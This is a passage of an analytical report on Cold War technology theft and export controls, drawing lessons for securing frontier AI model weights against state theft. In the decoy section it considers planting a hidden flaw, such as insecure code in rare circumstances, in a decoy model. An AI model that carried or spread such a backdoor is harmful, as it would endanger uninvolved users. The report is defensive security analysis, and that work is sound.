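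The National Security Archive's *Agent Farewell and the Siberian Pipeline Explosion* (2013) repeats the story but acknowledges that the Archive's researchers found no government documents to support it and relied largely on Reed. Weiss, who devised the deception, mentions flawed turbines on a gas pipeline but no explosion. An Inside Story review of Thomas Rid's book on cyber war cites technical experts who thought such code would have been almost impossible to hide in 1982 software.

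Vasily Pchelintsev, who ran the KGB office in the region where the blast would likely have happened, told The Moscow Times (*KGB Veteran Denies CIA Caused '82 Blast*) that he knew of only one gas explosion there that year. It happened near Tobolsk in April. A government commission blamed builders who had not weighed the pipe down in marshy ground or given it a bend to absorb changes in temperature. Chelyabinsk lost its gas for a day, and the pipeline to Western Europe was not involved. A KGB veteran has an obvious motive to deny an embarrassing defeat, so his account does not settle whether the CIA caused an explosion.

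The dates are harder to explain away. Different versions of the story put the explosion anywhere from April to the end of October. Weiss made his proposal in January, and Reed said the software ran normally for four or five months. Even if the software had been delivered on the day of the proposal, it could not have caused an explosion before May, so it did not cause the April explosion that Pchelintsev described. An October explosion would fit, but there is no good independent evidence that one took place.

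### Whether Soviet collection recovered

Weiss wrote that the heart of Soviet technology collection "crumbled and would not recover". The Pentagon's 1985 paper reported that collectors filled about 50 percent more requirements a year in the early 1980s than in the late 1970s, but this may not contradict him, because much of the rise probably came before the expulsions of 1983. Vetrov made his last delivery in early 1982 by Oleson's account, or by that November according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, so his documents could cover at most two years of the 1981–1985 plan. The paper also predicted that the Soviets would satisfy more than 5,000 requirements under that plan, but according to the National Academies panel, this was a Soviet projection. It was made before the expulsions, so it can't show that the collectors survived them. The paper also said that collection had become more difficult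 and costly for the Soviets than ever before.

Later evidence is a bigger problem for Weiss. The National Academies' *Evidence on the Acquisition of Sensitive Western Technology*, which draws on secret intelligence up to the end of 1990, concluded that collection had "continued unabated" from 1985 to 1990 and could find no overall change in Soviet efforts in the late 1980s. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that in those years Bulgaria set up more than 200 companies abroad at the KGB's request to steal Western technology. The East German informants delivered the one-megabit memory chip in 1988.

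The panel had better evidence about Soviet efforts than about their results, and no unclassified source as good as Vetrov had appeared since, so the quality of what the Soviets obtained may have fallen without the panel noticing. Weiss may also be right about Line X in Western Europe, where the expulsions were concentrated. But the Soviet Union had other collectors, and expelling diplomats does little to stop a businessman with a network of front companies. By 1990 most successful acquisitions came from diversion and from legal purchases in countries outside CoCom.

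### Eleven years and one volunteer

Directorate T had existed for about eleven years before the West obtained detailed records of its work, and those records came from a volunteer, Vetrov. The French deserve some credit, because he had a French contact he trusted. Kumagai, whose letter exposed the Toshiba sale, was also a disgruntled insider. Governments can encourage such people by offering safety or money, but they can't count on one appearing.

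This case shows that a large programme can run for a decade while officials report no evidence of it, although we cannot infer from one case how long programmes usually stay hidden. That no state theft of a frontier model's weights has been publicly confirmed is therefore only weak evidence that none has happened.

Anyone guarding secrets can also learn from the KGB's experience with Vetrov. The KGB vetted its officers and watched them closely, yet he copied records of its worldwide operations for most of a year or longer. His job gave him access to far more than one operation, and he had a grievance. The KGB found him out only after he was in prison for another crime.

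### What AI developers can see for themselves

Copying a file leaves at most a log entry, and many similar entries come from legitimate use. If a company runs its model on 1,000 groups of servers, and each group reloads the weights once a week, the log will show about 143 full reads of the file every day. A thief adds one more. Counting reads would not reveal the theft, so security staff have to notice that the wrong account read the file or that the data went somewhere unusual.

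When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had begun limiting how fast data could leave the systems holding its weights, and that access to the weights required approval from two people. A lone insider would therefore need an accomplice or a way around the approval requirement. Anthropic later admitted that its safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders, which suggests that such controls still need much improvement.

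Logs are useful only if someone reads them. Google's records showed that Linwei Ding had been uploading confidential files, but according to the indictment, the company searched them only after learning that he had presented himself in Beijing as the head of a start-up. Automatic alarms would help, but they would also flag innocent people. If a company monitors 1,000 employees and wrongly flags 1 percent of them each month, it must investigate about 120 false alarms a year to catch perhaps one spy. It can reduce that burden by giving fewer people access to the weights.

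Vetting before hiring can catch false employment histories and serious debts, but a private company cannot search intelligence files for a candidate's foreign contacts. Checks on current employees are at least as important, because people's finances and loyalties change after they are hired. Vetrov, for example, approached the French ten years after he left Paris.

### Warnings from governments

Governments can sometimes detect a theft from the thief's side, as France did through Vetrov. In July 2025 the White House's *AI Action Plan* called on federal agencies, including intelligence services, to help AI developers protect themselves against hackers and insider threats. It also proposed a centre, led by the Department of Homeland Security, for sharing warnings about AI security. In September 2026 three agencies published their advisory on distillation. But Brianna Rosen's call that December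 for classified threat assessments suggests that developers were still not getting enough information about threats.

Officials may have good reason to delay a warning. While Vetrov was active, the CIA let only a few people read his material, because a wave of arrests could have exposed him. Rotsch kept his job at MBB until 1984. A modern agency with a source inside a foreign laboratory would face the same choice between protecting the source and telling a company which employee to watch. It might compromise by recommending tighter controls for everyone, without saying why.

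Developers also have to tell governments what they find. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies that sign it to report a serious security breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning about it. California's 2025 frontier AI law requires developers to report unauthorised access to weights, or their theft, only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service quietly copied a model, the developer would probably not have to report it under the California law, even though early warning could help other developers find the same intruder.

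### Recognising a stolen model

If a suspicious model appears on the market, investigators can use its weights to trace where it came from. Two models trained separately end up with unrelated weights, even if they have the same architecture. The correlation between two unrelated sets of a million weights is typically around 0.001, positive or negative, while the correlation between a model and a lightly modified copy is close to 1. A thief can disguise a copy by reordering its internal units, which changes the file without changing the model's answers, but investigators can search for such a reordering.

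Investigators who can't get a suspected copy's weights have to compare its answers with the original model's. Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena tested this approach on more than 600 models in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025). Their method found 80 to 90 percent of the models derived from another, and was right 90 to 95 percent of the time when it identified one. The largest model tested had 4 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model. Similar answers also don't by themselves prove that weights were stolen, because a model that a competitor distilled through ordinary paid access may resemble the original too.

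A developer can also mark a model in advance, for example by training it to give an odd answer to a secret question. After a Mistral model leaked in early 2024, anyone could already download it by the time the company's chief executive said that the copy carried a watermark and had come from an employee of an early customer.

All these methods work only if the thief lets others use the model or see its weights. They could deter a company that wants to sell a stolen model under its own name, but investigators would have nothing to test if an intelligence service ran the model on two servers in a closed building.

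### Arrests and decoys

When Swedish and West German authorities seized Richard Müller's computers, Moscow did not get those machines. But police who seize a stolen weights file recover only that copy. The thief may have sent others abroad, and nobody can prove that every copy is gone. Ding's conviction in January 2026 likewise could not undo whatever anyone had learned from the documents he took. An arrest can still stop the same thief from taking the next model, and the company may learn from it how the first theft happened.

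Decoys could give earlier warning. A company can store a false weights file that no legitimate software opens, so any attempt to read it is suspicious. The company then does not have to pick one theft out of 143 daily readings, although an insider who knows which file is real can ignore the decoy.

Weiss's idea of contaminating what the thief collects is harder to apply to weights. A Soviet factory might need months to discover that a turbine was flawed, but a thief can run a stolen model on standard test questions in an afternoon. A decoy that passed those tests would have to be a capable model, so the developer would give away something valuable. The decoy could contain a hidden flaw that ordinary tests might miss, such as a tendency to write insecure code in rare circumstances. That would worry an intelligence service that planned to use the model for its own software. But if the file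 spread further, the flaw could harm people who had nothing to do with the theft.

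## What controls and security cost

*Balancing the National Interest*, the 1987 report of the National Academies panel on export controls, estimated that Cold War export controls cost the United States $9.3 billion and 188,000 jobs in 1985 alone. This is the most quoted estimate of what the controls cost. It covers less than the whole embargo, although it is often taken for the total.

### The 1987 estimate

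The panel commissioned the figure from an economic consultant, William Finan. His *Estimate of Direct Economic Costs Associated with U.S. National Security Controls* started from a small industry that made analytic instruments, which laboratories use to identify and measure substances. In April 1984 the Commerce Department stopped requiring licences for about half the categories of these instruments, but eight months later it reimposed many of the requirements. According to the National Academies' *An Assessment of U.S. National Security Export Controls*, the first change raised exports by about 7 percent and the second cut them by 12 percent, after adjusting for exchange rates, prices and foreign demand.

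Finan took 10 percent as the typical loss on exports that needed an individual licence and went to CoCom countries. He then used judgement to adjust the rate for other destinations and types of licence.

| Component | Billions of dollars | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Lost sales to Western countries | 5.9 | The 10 percent rate, raised for some destinations and halved for bulk licences |
| Lost sales to the Soviet bloc | 1.4 | A guess that American firms could win a tenth of the market for goods that needed no licence |
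| Licences denied | 0.5 | Value of the refused applications |
| Administration | 0.5 | Survey of exporters |
| Reduced research | 0.5 | Share of lost sales that would have paid for research |
| Lost profits | 0.5 | Average profit on lost sales, including those of foreign subsidiaries |

The first two rows add up to $7.3 billion in lost exports. Finan multiplied that by 25,800 jobs per billion dollars to get 188,000 jobs. The Christian Science Monitor's *Battle once again joined over US limits on high-tech exports* described the whole $9.3 billion as lost sales, which overstates them by more than a quarter.

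The estimate compares the American system of 1985 with one in which every CoCom member applied the same controls. It therefore leaves out the cost of the allies' shared embargo and mostly measures the cost to the United States of being stricter and slower than its partners. In principle, the United States could have avoided most of this cost and still denied the Soviet Union the same goods.

Finan called his figure conservative because it omitted several costs, such as lost sales by small firms that never tried to export. But the figure is also biased upward. It counts some money twice by adding lost sales to the profits and research those sales would have funded. A lost sale also costs the economy less than the sale price, because the workers and materials can usually make something else. The Congressional Research Service (2000) made this point about lost-sales figures generally, and estimated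 that export controls cost the economy between $500 million and $14 billion a year in the late 1990s.

The 10 percent rate is also uncertain. Buyers of analytic instruments could often turn to German or Japanese makers, but buyers of large computers or airliners had fewer alternatives. At 7 percent, the loss on sales to Western countries would be $4.1 billion, and at 12 percent it would be $7.1 billion. The panel said it had not based its recommendations on Finan's numbers. The numbers are good evidence that the cost was billions of dollars a year, but not that it was $9.3 billion.

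### The Pentagon's reply

Richard Perle, the assistant defense secretary whose office oversaw export controls, criticized the panel more than its calculations. The Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds* reports that he called its members "largely interested parties", since they included officers of Hewlett-Packard and General Electric, and complained of unproven assertions. But the panel's chairman, Lew Allen, had run the National Security Agency, and its other members included a former defense secretary and a former deputy director of the CIA.

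The Defense Department estimated the benefits of export controls. Its experts examined about 2,000 licence applications, mostly rejected, for exports to the Soviet bloc, and picked out 79 that involved important technology. They judged that approving the 79 would have forced the United States and its allies to spend an extra $7.3 to $14.6 billion on defence over 13 years, or about $0.6 to $1.1 billion a year. The experts did not examine whether the Soviets could have bought the same things elsewhere or made good use of them. When the panel asked for the supporting data, the department did not provide it.

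The $1 billion of benefits came from refusing the Soviet bloc a few very sensitive items, while the $9 billion of costs came mostly from licensing ordinary goods for friendly countries. Comparing the two totals therefore doesn't show that the controls were a bad bargain. Finan estimated that 94 percent of licensed trade fell below the highest level of military sensitivity. A shorter list of controlled goods would probably have removed most of the cost and kept most of the benefit.

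### Licences, delays and Operation Exodus

Applications for individual licences rose from 71,369 in fiscal 1981 to 122,606 in fiscal 1985. Nine in ten were for exports to countries outside the communist world, and a third of the applications were for goods that CoCom members could sell even to the Soviet bloc without asking one another.

The Commerce Department reported that it processed an export license application in 27 days on average. Exporters reported 54, partly because they counted from the day they posted the form. Japan usually answered within two or three days for Western destinations. The average mattered less than the slowest cases, because an exporter could not tell in advance which applications would be delayed. About 5 percent took more than 100 days, or roughly 6,000 a year at the 1985 volume. One company waited 910 days for permission to sell a $450,000 instrument to a medical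 research institute in Eastern Europe. While it waited, a German competitor sold several similar machines in the bloc.

Small companies' applications took 25 percent longer than those of large exporters, and officials were two and a half times as likely to refuse them. Of the 170 companies that answered the panel's survey, 52 percent said they had lost sales in the past year mainly because of the controls.

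Some of the growth in applications came from tougher enforcement. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The Untouchables*, the US Customs Service launched Operation Exodus in 1981 and set up a special unit to pursue high-technology smugglers. In a New Jersey sting described in Time's *Taking the low road to China*, 20 agents arrested five people who thought they had closed a $1.25 million deal. The agents accused them of conspiring to smuggle military equipment to China.

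Exodus inspectors seized or held many shipments, but seizures are a poor measure of what the operation kept from Moscow. Many small exporters had not known that they needed licences, so inspectors often caught missing paperwork rather than smuggling. The National Academies panel credited Exodus with making exporters follow the rules, but said nobody knew whether it had reduced deliberate diversion. Officers abroad complained that Washington had them looking for common, low-technology goods, and one told the panel, "We spend most of our time chasing after PCs."

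### What the government spends now

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had a budget of about $191 million in fiscal 2025 and fewer than 600 staff. Congress raised the budget to about $235 million for fiscal 2026. American goods exports exceed $2 trillion a year, so the bureau has roughly 11 cents for every $1,000 of exports.

Most of those exports need no licence, so it is fairer to compare the bureau's budget with the value of the goods that smugglers want. At the price in the Lui indictment, the budget would buy about 840 AI servers. The servers in the Supermicro case alone sold for $2.5 billion, more than ten times the budget. In 2025 the bureau reportedly had one export control officer for Southeast Asia, the alleged route in both cases.

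A bigger budget would not help much if officers spent it on goods of little importance, as they did under Exodus. But the chip controls cover far fewer products than the Cold War list, so it is easier to spend the money well.

### Lost chip sales

Nvidia said the April 2025 restriction on its H20 chip had prevented $2.5 billion in sales that quarter and would prevent about $8 billion in the next. It also took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments. The $2.5 billion alone is over ten times what the bureau spends in a year, so these controls cost companies far more than they cost the government.

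Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that the controls also help China's chip industry. Chinese customers who can't buy American chips buy from Huawei and other domestic suppliers instead, which gives those suppliers more money to invest in better chips and leaves American firms with less to spend on research.

American exporters sometimes lost Cold War customers permanently. According to the Multinational Monitor (1987), Caterpillar's share of the Soviet market for its machinery fell from 85 percent in 1978 to about 15 percent in 1984. It lost most of that business to the Japanese company Komatsu while it waited for licences, and did not regain it after the United States lifted its pipeline sanctions. Merton's *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today* reports that the American share of the world market for commercial satellites fell from 73 percent in 1995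 to 25 percent in 2005, and attributes the fall to export controls that strengthened European competitors. But Congress passed those controls in a law for fiscal 1999, so they cannot explain any decline before then.

In both cases, American firms lost business to companies in allied countries. The Soviet Union did not gain a tractor industry from Komatsu's sales, nor did China gain a satellite industry from Europe's. Chinese chip buyers turn mainly to Chinese suppliers, so the Cold War examples understate the risk that controls will help the target country build its own industry.

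Supporters of the controls reply that Nvidia has had more orders than it can fill, so a chip that does not go to China goes to another buyer and the lost sale costs Nvidia little. In the quarter when Nvidia expected to lose $8 billion of H20 sales, its total revenue was 56 percent higher than a year earlier. Supporters also argue that Chinese chipmakers lack advanced equipment more than money, and that Beijing would favour domestic chips anyway. The roughly 600,000 approved H200s stuck in Hong Kong, worth $18 billion at an illustrative $30,000 each, support the last point.

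The reply is convincing for the most advanced chips, as long as they remain scarce and China cannot buy the machines to make them. It is weaker for the less advanced chipmaking equipment that Chinese toolmakers can already produce, because a ban on American sales gives those firms guaranteed customers and the money to improve.

### The price of SL4 and SL5

The largest published cost estimate for AI developers is for Security Level 5 (SL5), the top of RAND's security scale. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, estimates that building full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. He wants the government to own them and run them with private partners, as it does its nuclear laboratories.

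That sum would pay for much more than security. A one-gigawatt AI data centre costs tens of billions of dollars even with ordinary protection, mostly because of its chips. The cost of security is only the extra spending needed to make the centre secure. Nobody has built such a centre at SL5, so any percentage is a guess. If security added 10 percent to the cost of a $40 billion centre, it would cost $4 billion.

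Delay could cost as much as construction. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that starting a year late would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life. At that rate, a three-month delay at a one-gigawatt centre would cost about $1.25 billion. Developers can reduce this cost by planning early, because security features are simpler and cheaper to build in at the outset than to add later, as IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* points out.

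Securing the weights would slow research. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft written with help from AI companies' security staff, would confine each copy of the most sensitive weights to one building. Large transfers between buildings would have to travel on encrypted drives. According to the draft, this may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. Staff would also have to test and sign all code before it could run near the weights.

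SL4 would probably need less new construction, so lost research time may be most of its cost. Suppose it slowed a company with 1,000 researchers by 5 percent. If each researcher costs $1 million a year, the company would waste $50 million a year in pay, which a leading developer can afford. It would also fall 18 days further behind its previous schedule each year, and that delay may matter more than the money.

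Hiring would get harder too. The draft standard sorts staff into five levels by what they can access. For the top two levels, investigators would interview the employee and people who know them. Only staff at the highest level could enter the most sensitive areas unescorted. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private vetting can be good enough without government help. Nevo suggests that companies may need exceptions to employment law, and the rules on nuclear plants offer a precedent. AI companies depend heavily on foreign researchers, who would probably wait longest to be vetted because their records are abroad.

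The draft standard addresses these burdens by having developers prepare now but postpone most of the restrictions. Developers would start early on the buildings and chip features that take years, so that they could reach SL5 within six months of deciding they needed it. This would spare researchers the daily inconvenience for a while, but a company would still have to pay for buildings it might never use at SL5.

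Nevo doubts that competing companies will voluntarily spend enough on security. A company that spends heavily on it falls behind rivals that don't, and suffers only part of the harm if a foreign state steals or tampers with its model. Both are good reasons for the government to pay part of the cost or impose the same requirements on every company.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The export directive of June 12, 2026 shows the harm a badly targeted control can do. It concerned only foreign nationals, but Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported the next day that all customers had lost both models. Commerce ended the directive after 18 days.

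For every $1 billion a year that the two models were earning, 18 days of lost sales would come to about $49 million. Anthropic probably lost less than this, because customers could fall back on its older models. Customers' losses are harder to estimate. A company that had built a product on Fable had to test a replacement at short notice, and some of the money it spent would have gone to Anthropic's competitors.

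Developers could avoid most of the burden on Americans by setting up identity checks in advance, so the June shutdown is a poor guide to the burden of a permanent control on foreign access. It also provides no evidence about the benefits, because nobody has shown that a foreign intelligence service would have used either model in those 18 days.

The lasting harm may be a loss of trust. In the 1980s, European companies told the National Academies panel that they were switching suppliers because they no longer considered the United States reliable, and the pipeline sanctions had helped persuade them. Anthropic could look for the same effect by comparing its foreign and American customers' spending before and after June. The panel's researchers made a similar comparison for analytic instruments.

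### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks. The company wanted the time to improve security and alignment (making a model's goals and behaviour match what its developers intend). He said no incident had prompted the decision, and smaller-scale research continued.

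Such a delay is expensive mainly because it postpones sales. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) cites projections of $1 to $3 billion for developing each leading model in late 2027, but a company that waits does not lose that money. If the new model would bring in an extra $10 billion a year, a six-week delay would postpone about $1.2 billion in sales. Anthropic evidently thought the improvements were worth such a sacrifice, which is better evidence that it valued them than a promise would be. But the improvements covered both security and alignment, so the six weeks do not measure the cost of security alone.

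Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, modelled the delay as postponing dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days, or one day for every two or three weeks of waiting. The ratio is plausible because other developers kept working and Anthropic's own researchers could go on improving their methods, but it depends on the model's assumptions about how much one company's schedule affects the rest of the field. It is also a poor guide to Anthropic's position, since the company could lose most of six weeks to a rival while the field lost three days.

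If the forecast is about right, the pause by itself gives the world very little extra time to prepare. Its value for containment depends on whether Anthropic's weights are harder to steal by the time training starts in January.

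## How much delay Cold War controls produced

Export controls were mainly supposed to cause delay, but nobody has measured how much they caused. The published figures mostly give the West's lead over the Soviet Union in some technology, whatever caused it, and they range from two to 15 years.

### The published estimates

*Hard Then, Harder Now* reports that Maurice Mountain, who directed the Defense Department's export control work, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. Most of the later figures came from intelligence analysts. The CIA's *Summary Report on Technology Transfer to Communist Countries* (1981) assessed Soviet chips, and its *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) compared computers and their parts. Merton describes a 1986 CIA report on the semiconductor industry. Weiss cites the longest estimate, which comes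 from Roald Sagdeev, a former science adviser to Mikhail Gorbachev.

| Source | What it measures | Western lead in years |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain, 1978 | Electronics | 2–5 |
| CIA, 1981 | Chip design | About 3 |
| CIA, 1981 | Chip production | About 9 |
| Office of the Secretary of Defense, 1985 | Microelectronics in the mid-1970s | 10–12 |
| Office of the Secretary of Defense, 1985 | Microelectronics in 1985 | 4–6 |
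| CIA, 1985 | Microprocessors | 4–6 |
| CIA, 1985 | Mainframe computers | 7–8 |
| CIA, 1985 | High-performance disk drives | About 10 |
| CIA, 1986 | Semiconductor industry | 8–9 |
| Sagdeev, 1994 | Computers and microelectronics | 15 |

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as having a technology. The CIA's 1985 figures compare the dates when each side first delivered equivalent civilian products. Its analysts thought the American lead would be at least several years longer if they also counted quantity and quality. For mainframes, they estimated that this would add about four years, making the lead 11 or 12 years. So a Soviet institute could have a working copy of a chip within a few years, even though Soviet factories took closer to nine years to make it well and in volume.

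This casts some doubt on the Defense Department's claim that Soviet acquisitions cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6. The department did not define the lead it was measuring. In 1981 the CIA put the lag in chip production at nine years, and in 1986 it put the whole industry's lag at eight to nine, so the Soviets may have been catching up in samples but hardly at all in production. The department's starting figure is also hard to reconcile with Mountain's 1978 estimate of two to five years, which he made while working on the same problem for the same department.

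Only Mountain's figure refers to controls, and it gives the size of a lead they helped produce, without isolating their share. If he was right about the lead, controls delayed Soviet electronics by between zero and five years, since even without controls the Soviets would hardly have overtaken the Americans.

### Research saved, weapons no earlier

Soviet reports claimed that Western material saved up to two years on weapons research projects already well advanced and up to five years on those at an early stage. For example, Western documents cut two years from research on a new generation of munitions fuzes. Yet the Office of the Secretary of Defense wrote that the basic time the Soviets needed to field weapons stayed about the same.

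Both statements can be true because a weapon can't be finished before its slowest part. Suppose a new fighter needs eight years for its engine and eight for its radar. Stolen documents that cut the radar to three years would not make the fighter ready any sooner, because the engine would still take eight. But the designers could spend the spare five years on a better radar. The Defense Department thought Western technology let the Soviets field more sophisticated and effective weapons, so the gain seems to have been mostly in quality.

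Soviet procurement rules had a similar effect. According to the National Intelligence Council, officials largely froze a weapon's technology once they approved its development, then enforced a strict schedule. They added improvements in later versions, and each type of weapon got a new or modernised model every five to ten years. A document that reached the designers before the freeze could improve the weapon without changing its schedule, but if it arrived a year later, the improvement had to wait for the next version.

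Weapons were also getting more complicated, so a new fighter that took as long to develop as the last one might have taken longer without Western help. The council's analysts probably had this in mind when they wrote that Western technology produced more capable systems sooner. The savings of two and five years were the best cases. Of the 4,000 to 5,000 projects that used Western material each year, more than a thousand skipped or shortened some stage of research.

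The same intelligence estimate gives another reason not to judge controls by the lead in the laboratory. The council put the American lead in computing at five to 15 years, depending on the technology, but the Soviets moved computer technology into deployed systems six years faster on average than the United States did. At that pace, a technology in which the Americans led by five years would reach Soviet weapons a year before American ones. With a 15-year lead, the Americans would still deploy it nine years earlier. Controls that added a year or two to a short lead may therefore have changed little on the battlefield.

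### Supercomputers, the best case for denial

Governments used the largest computers to design nuclear weapons and break codes. In 1974 President Nixon approved a policy on selling computers to communist countries, based on a study that Weiss had led. The White House's *National Security Decision Memorandum 247* (1974) required officials to review sales of powerful computers case by case and limit them to "demonstrably peaceful applications". Weiss recalls a stricter policy that prohibited the export of the largest machines. Under the memorandum's terms, a civilian institute might have been able to buy a computer that a weapons laboratory could not lawfully buy.

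The memorandum relaxed the rules for smaller computers, raising the processing-rate limit for the simplest form of approval from 8 million to 32 million bits per second. It kept the restrictions on technology for designing and making computers. According to Weiss, the Soviets were already more than a decade behind in computers during the early years of détente, so the memorandum can at most have prolonged an existing lag.

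The American company Cray delivered its first supercomputer in 1976. Nine years later, the CIA still knew of no Soviet machine in the same class and expected none before 1985. Weiss says Line X never obtained a design for one. Sagdeev thought the lack of a Soviet-made supercomputer was the most striking sign of how backward the country's computing was.

Controls probably explain most of the Soviet delay in having a supercomputer at all. Cray delivered an average of seven a year between 1976 and 1984, few enough for officials to keep track of every one. If the Soviet Union could otherwise have bought one in 1978, controls had delayed it by at least seven years by 1985. It might have struggled to pay, since Weiss's study found the country short of means to pay for large imports. But the study also assumed that Moscow would spend what it had on the most powerful machines, and even one would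 have helped its weapons designers.

Soviet industry was mostly to blame for the delay in *building* a supercomputer. The CIA listed nine reasons for the Soviet lag in computers, all domestic. They included poor coordination between designers and factories, and officials' fear that people would use computers for "antirevolutionary activity". The most ambitious Soviet machine of the time, the Elbrus-1, could in principle combine ten processors. But in 1982 a source told the CIA that all the Elbrus-1s he knew of had one processor, except one machine that had two. The analysts suspected that its programmers had not managed to write an operating system that could handle more. Soviet disk drives were also about a decade behind, so a faster processor would have spent much of its time waiting for data.

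One lawful purchase suggests what might have happened without controls. In December 1976, Japanese suppliers handed over a complete factory in Yerevan, with extensive documentation, for making plated-wire memory, a radiation-resistant type of computer memory. The plant was supposed to make 120 million bits of memory a year, but in its first 18 months it produced fewer than 8 million, less than 5 percent of its capacity. In its report, the CIA blamed the poor quality of Soviet metals rather than the Japanese equipment. The Japanese company stopped making plated-wire memory the year it delivered the factory. This is only one case, and new plants often start slowly, but a chip factory needs much purer materials than this one did.

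### Why the delay is so hard to calculate

To measure how long Cold War controls delayed the Soviet Union in getting a technology, a historian has to estimate when it would have got the technology without them, because nobody can observe that date. The length of the delay also depends on which outcome the historian chooses, such as owning a supercomputer or being able to build one.

Suppose a country that can import freely can get a new computer two years after its release. If it can't import, a strong domestic industry needs three years to make an equivalent and a weak one needs 15. The table shows how long the country's users have to wait.

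| | Imports allowed | Imports barred |
|---|---|---|
| Strong domestic industry | 2 years | 3 years |
| Weak domestic industry | 2 years | 15 years |

A country with a weak industry and no imports waits 15 years. Allowing imports would shorten the wait by 13 years, and strengthening the industry instead would shorten it by 12. These reductions add up to 25 years, more than the whole wait, because they mostly overlap. No single share of the 15 years can therefore be attributed to controls. Controls delayed the Soviets most where their industry was worst at making substitutes.

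The table describes outcomes for Soviet users of the technology, not for Soviet production. If Soviet engineers would have needed 15 years to build their own version whether or not they could buy a foreign one, controls did not delay Soviet production. Both outcomes matter, and people who call the embargo a success or a failure are often talking about different ones.

To estimate when the Soviets would have obtained a technology without controls, historians can look at goods they bought lawfully, such as chemical plants or the factory in Yerevan. But the West chose what to restrict partly by military importance, so the unrestricted industries may have had worse engineers and lower priority. Comparing periods of strict and loose controls is no easier, because Western technology was improving too. In 1985 the CIA expected the American lead in computers to grow by one to three years by 1986,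 mainly because American chips were improving and Soviet disk drives and other equipment were poor. An analyst who looked only at the lead might have credited that growth to the tighter controls that followed the invasion of Afghanistan.

Hanson's judgement that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development is reasonable given this evidence, but it includes no estimate of the delay in years. American officials once sounded more confident. Johnson (1973), in *Study of the COCOM System*, told President Nixon that all the agencies involved agreed that CoCom had been effective. They disagreed about whether to strengthen the embargo or shorten its list, so their agreement is some evidence that it was effective. But they all proposed keeping CoCom, and Johnson's memorandum gave no estimate of the delay.

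The CIA was more doubtful, and James Noren, one of its economists, later described it as "consistently bearish" about controls, according to Merton. The United States often failed to get its allies to adopt the same restrictions, and the Soviets could usually find substitutes inside their own bloc. In 1986 the agency said controls were only "possibly" a factor in the semiconductor gap. This is compatible with Hanson's view, since controls could have held back particular weapons without explaining why Soviet chip factories were so bad.

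Merton thinks the best indirect evidence that the controls worked is how hard the Soviet Union lobbied against them. The lobbying does suggest that the controls hurt, but a buyer would also lobby against rules that only raised its costs, even if it eventually got everything it wanted.

### Slower, more expensive or fewer

An estimate in years measures only how much later the Soviet Union acquired a technology. Controls could also make it pay more or limit it to fewer units.

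Some delay remained even when the Soviets acquired the technology they sought. The CIA estimated that once they had an American microprocessor, a team would need one to four years to work out how to copy it. With software, a novice could start making copies immediately.

Controls can raise the cost of a technology without delaying it, which makes the higher cost easy to overlook. The National Academies panel argued that denial forced the Soviet Union to spend heavily on its own research, including on dead ends that it could have avoided by copying. By Soviet estimates, documents on the American F-18 fighter saved about five years of radar development and research that would have cost $55 million in the United States. Without the documents, the Soviets might still have finished the radar on the same date by assigning more engineers to it. They could also make do with worse components by using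 more of them. Soviet long-range missiles carried three computers, while the American Minuteman carried one. Individual computers failed in Soviet test flights, but the CIA knew of no test that had failed because the set as a whole did.

Companies outside the communist world shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983. CIA analysts suspected that Soviet production was 100 to 1,000 times smaller, or between 60,000 and 600,000. They still thought the Soviet Union had enough computers for high-priority projects that needed only a few. Ordinary factories and the East European allies did not have enough.

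Low production volume can also cause delay. American manufacturers said that making chips in huge numbers quickly showed them which steps caused faults, and that this helped explain their low defect rate. Soviet factories made fewer chips, so they had fewer chances to learn. The factories themselves caused most of this shortage, but controls on chipmaking equipment probably made it worse. In 1981 the CIA predicted that tighter controls on such equipment would have a "serious impact" on military electronics in the Soviet bloc.

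### What the West managed to withhold

Controls succeeded with very large turbofan engines as well as large computers. The CIA's 1981 report describes active but unsuccessful Soviet efforts to get these engines, which power heavy transport aircraft such as the American C-5A. The first Soviet transport with comparable engines, the An-124, flew in 1982, 14 years after the C-5A. As with computers, some of that gap was due to Soviet industry's weakness, in this case in the materials and cooling methods that such engines need.

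The table ranks six technologies by how well denial worked, starting with the most successful cases. The ranking is a judgement.

| Technology | Size and complexity | Western suppliers | Servicing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supercomputers | Several tonnes, very complex | Very few | Constant | None by early 1985 |
| Large turbofan engines | Several tonnes, very complex | Very few | Regular | None by 1981 |
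| Chipmaking equipment | Movable by truck, complex | Many | Regular | More than 2,500 pieces in about ten years |
| Largest milling machines | Two storeys high, complex | Several | Regular | Obtained with the makers' help |
| Chips | Tiny, complex | Many | None | Perhaps 100 million a year |
| Software | Fits on a disk | Thousands of outlets | Little | Copied at once |

Controls did not reliably stop even bulky goods. Toshiba Machine's huge milling machines reached Leningrad. Before 1980 the Soviet Union lawfully bought hundreds of tons of the purified silicon that chip factories use, and after the West restricted it, diverters kept up the supply. Smaller goods were easier to smuggle, however. The Office of the Secretary of Defense thought trading companies might be shipping as many as 100 million chips a year to the Soviet bloc.

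The number of suppliers seems to have mattered more. Each additional supplier might cheat or make a mistake. In the mid-to-late 1970s a Danish firm sold the Soviets sound analysers that could help them identify American submarines, and said it had not known that CoCom restricted the analysers. With only a few suppliers and a few machines a year, officials had far less to watch.

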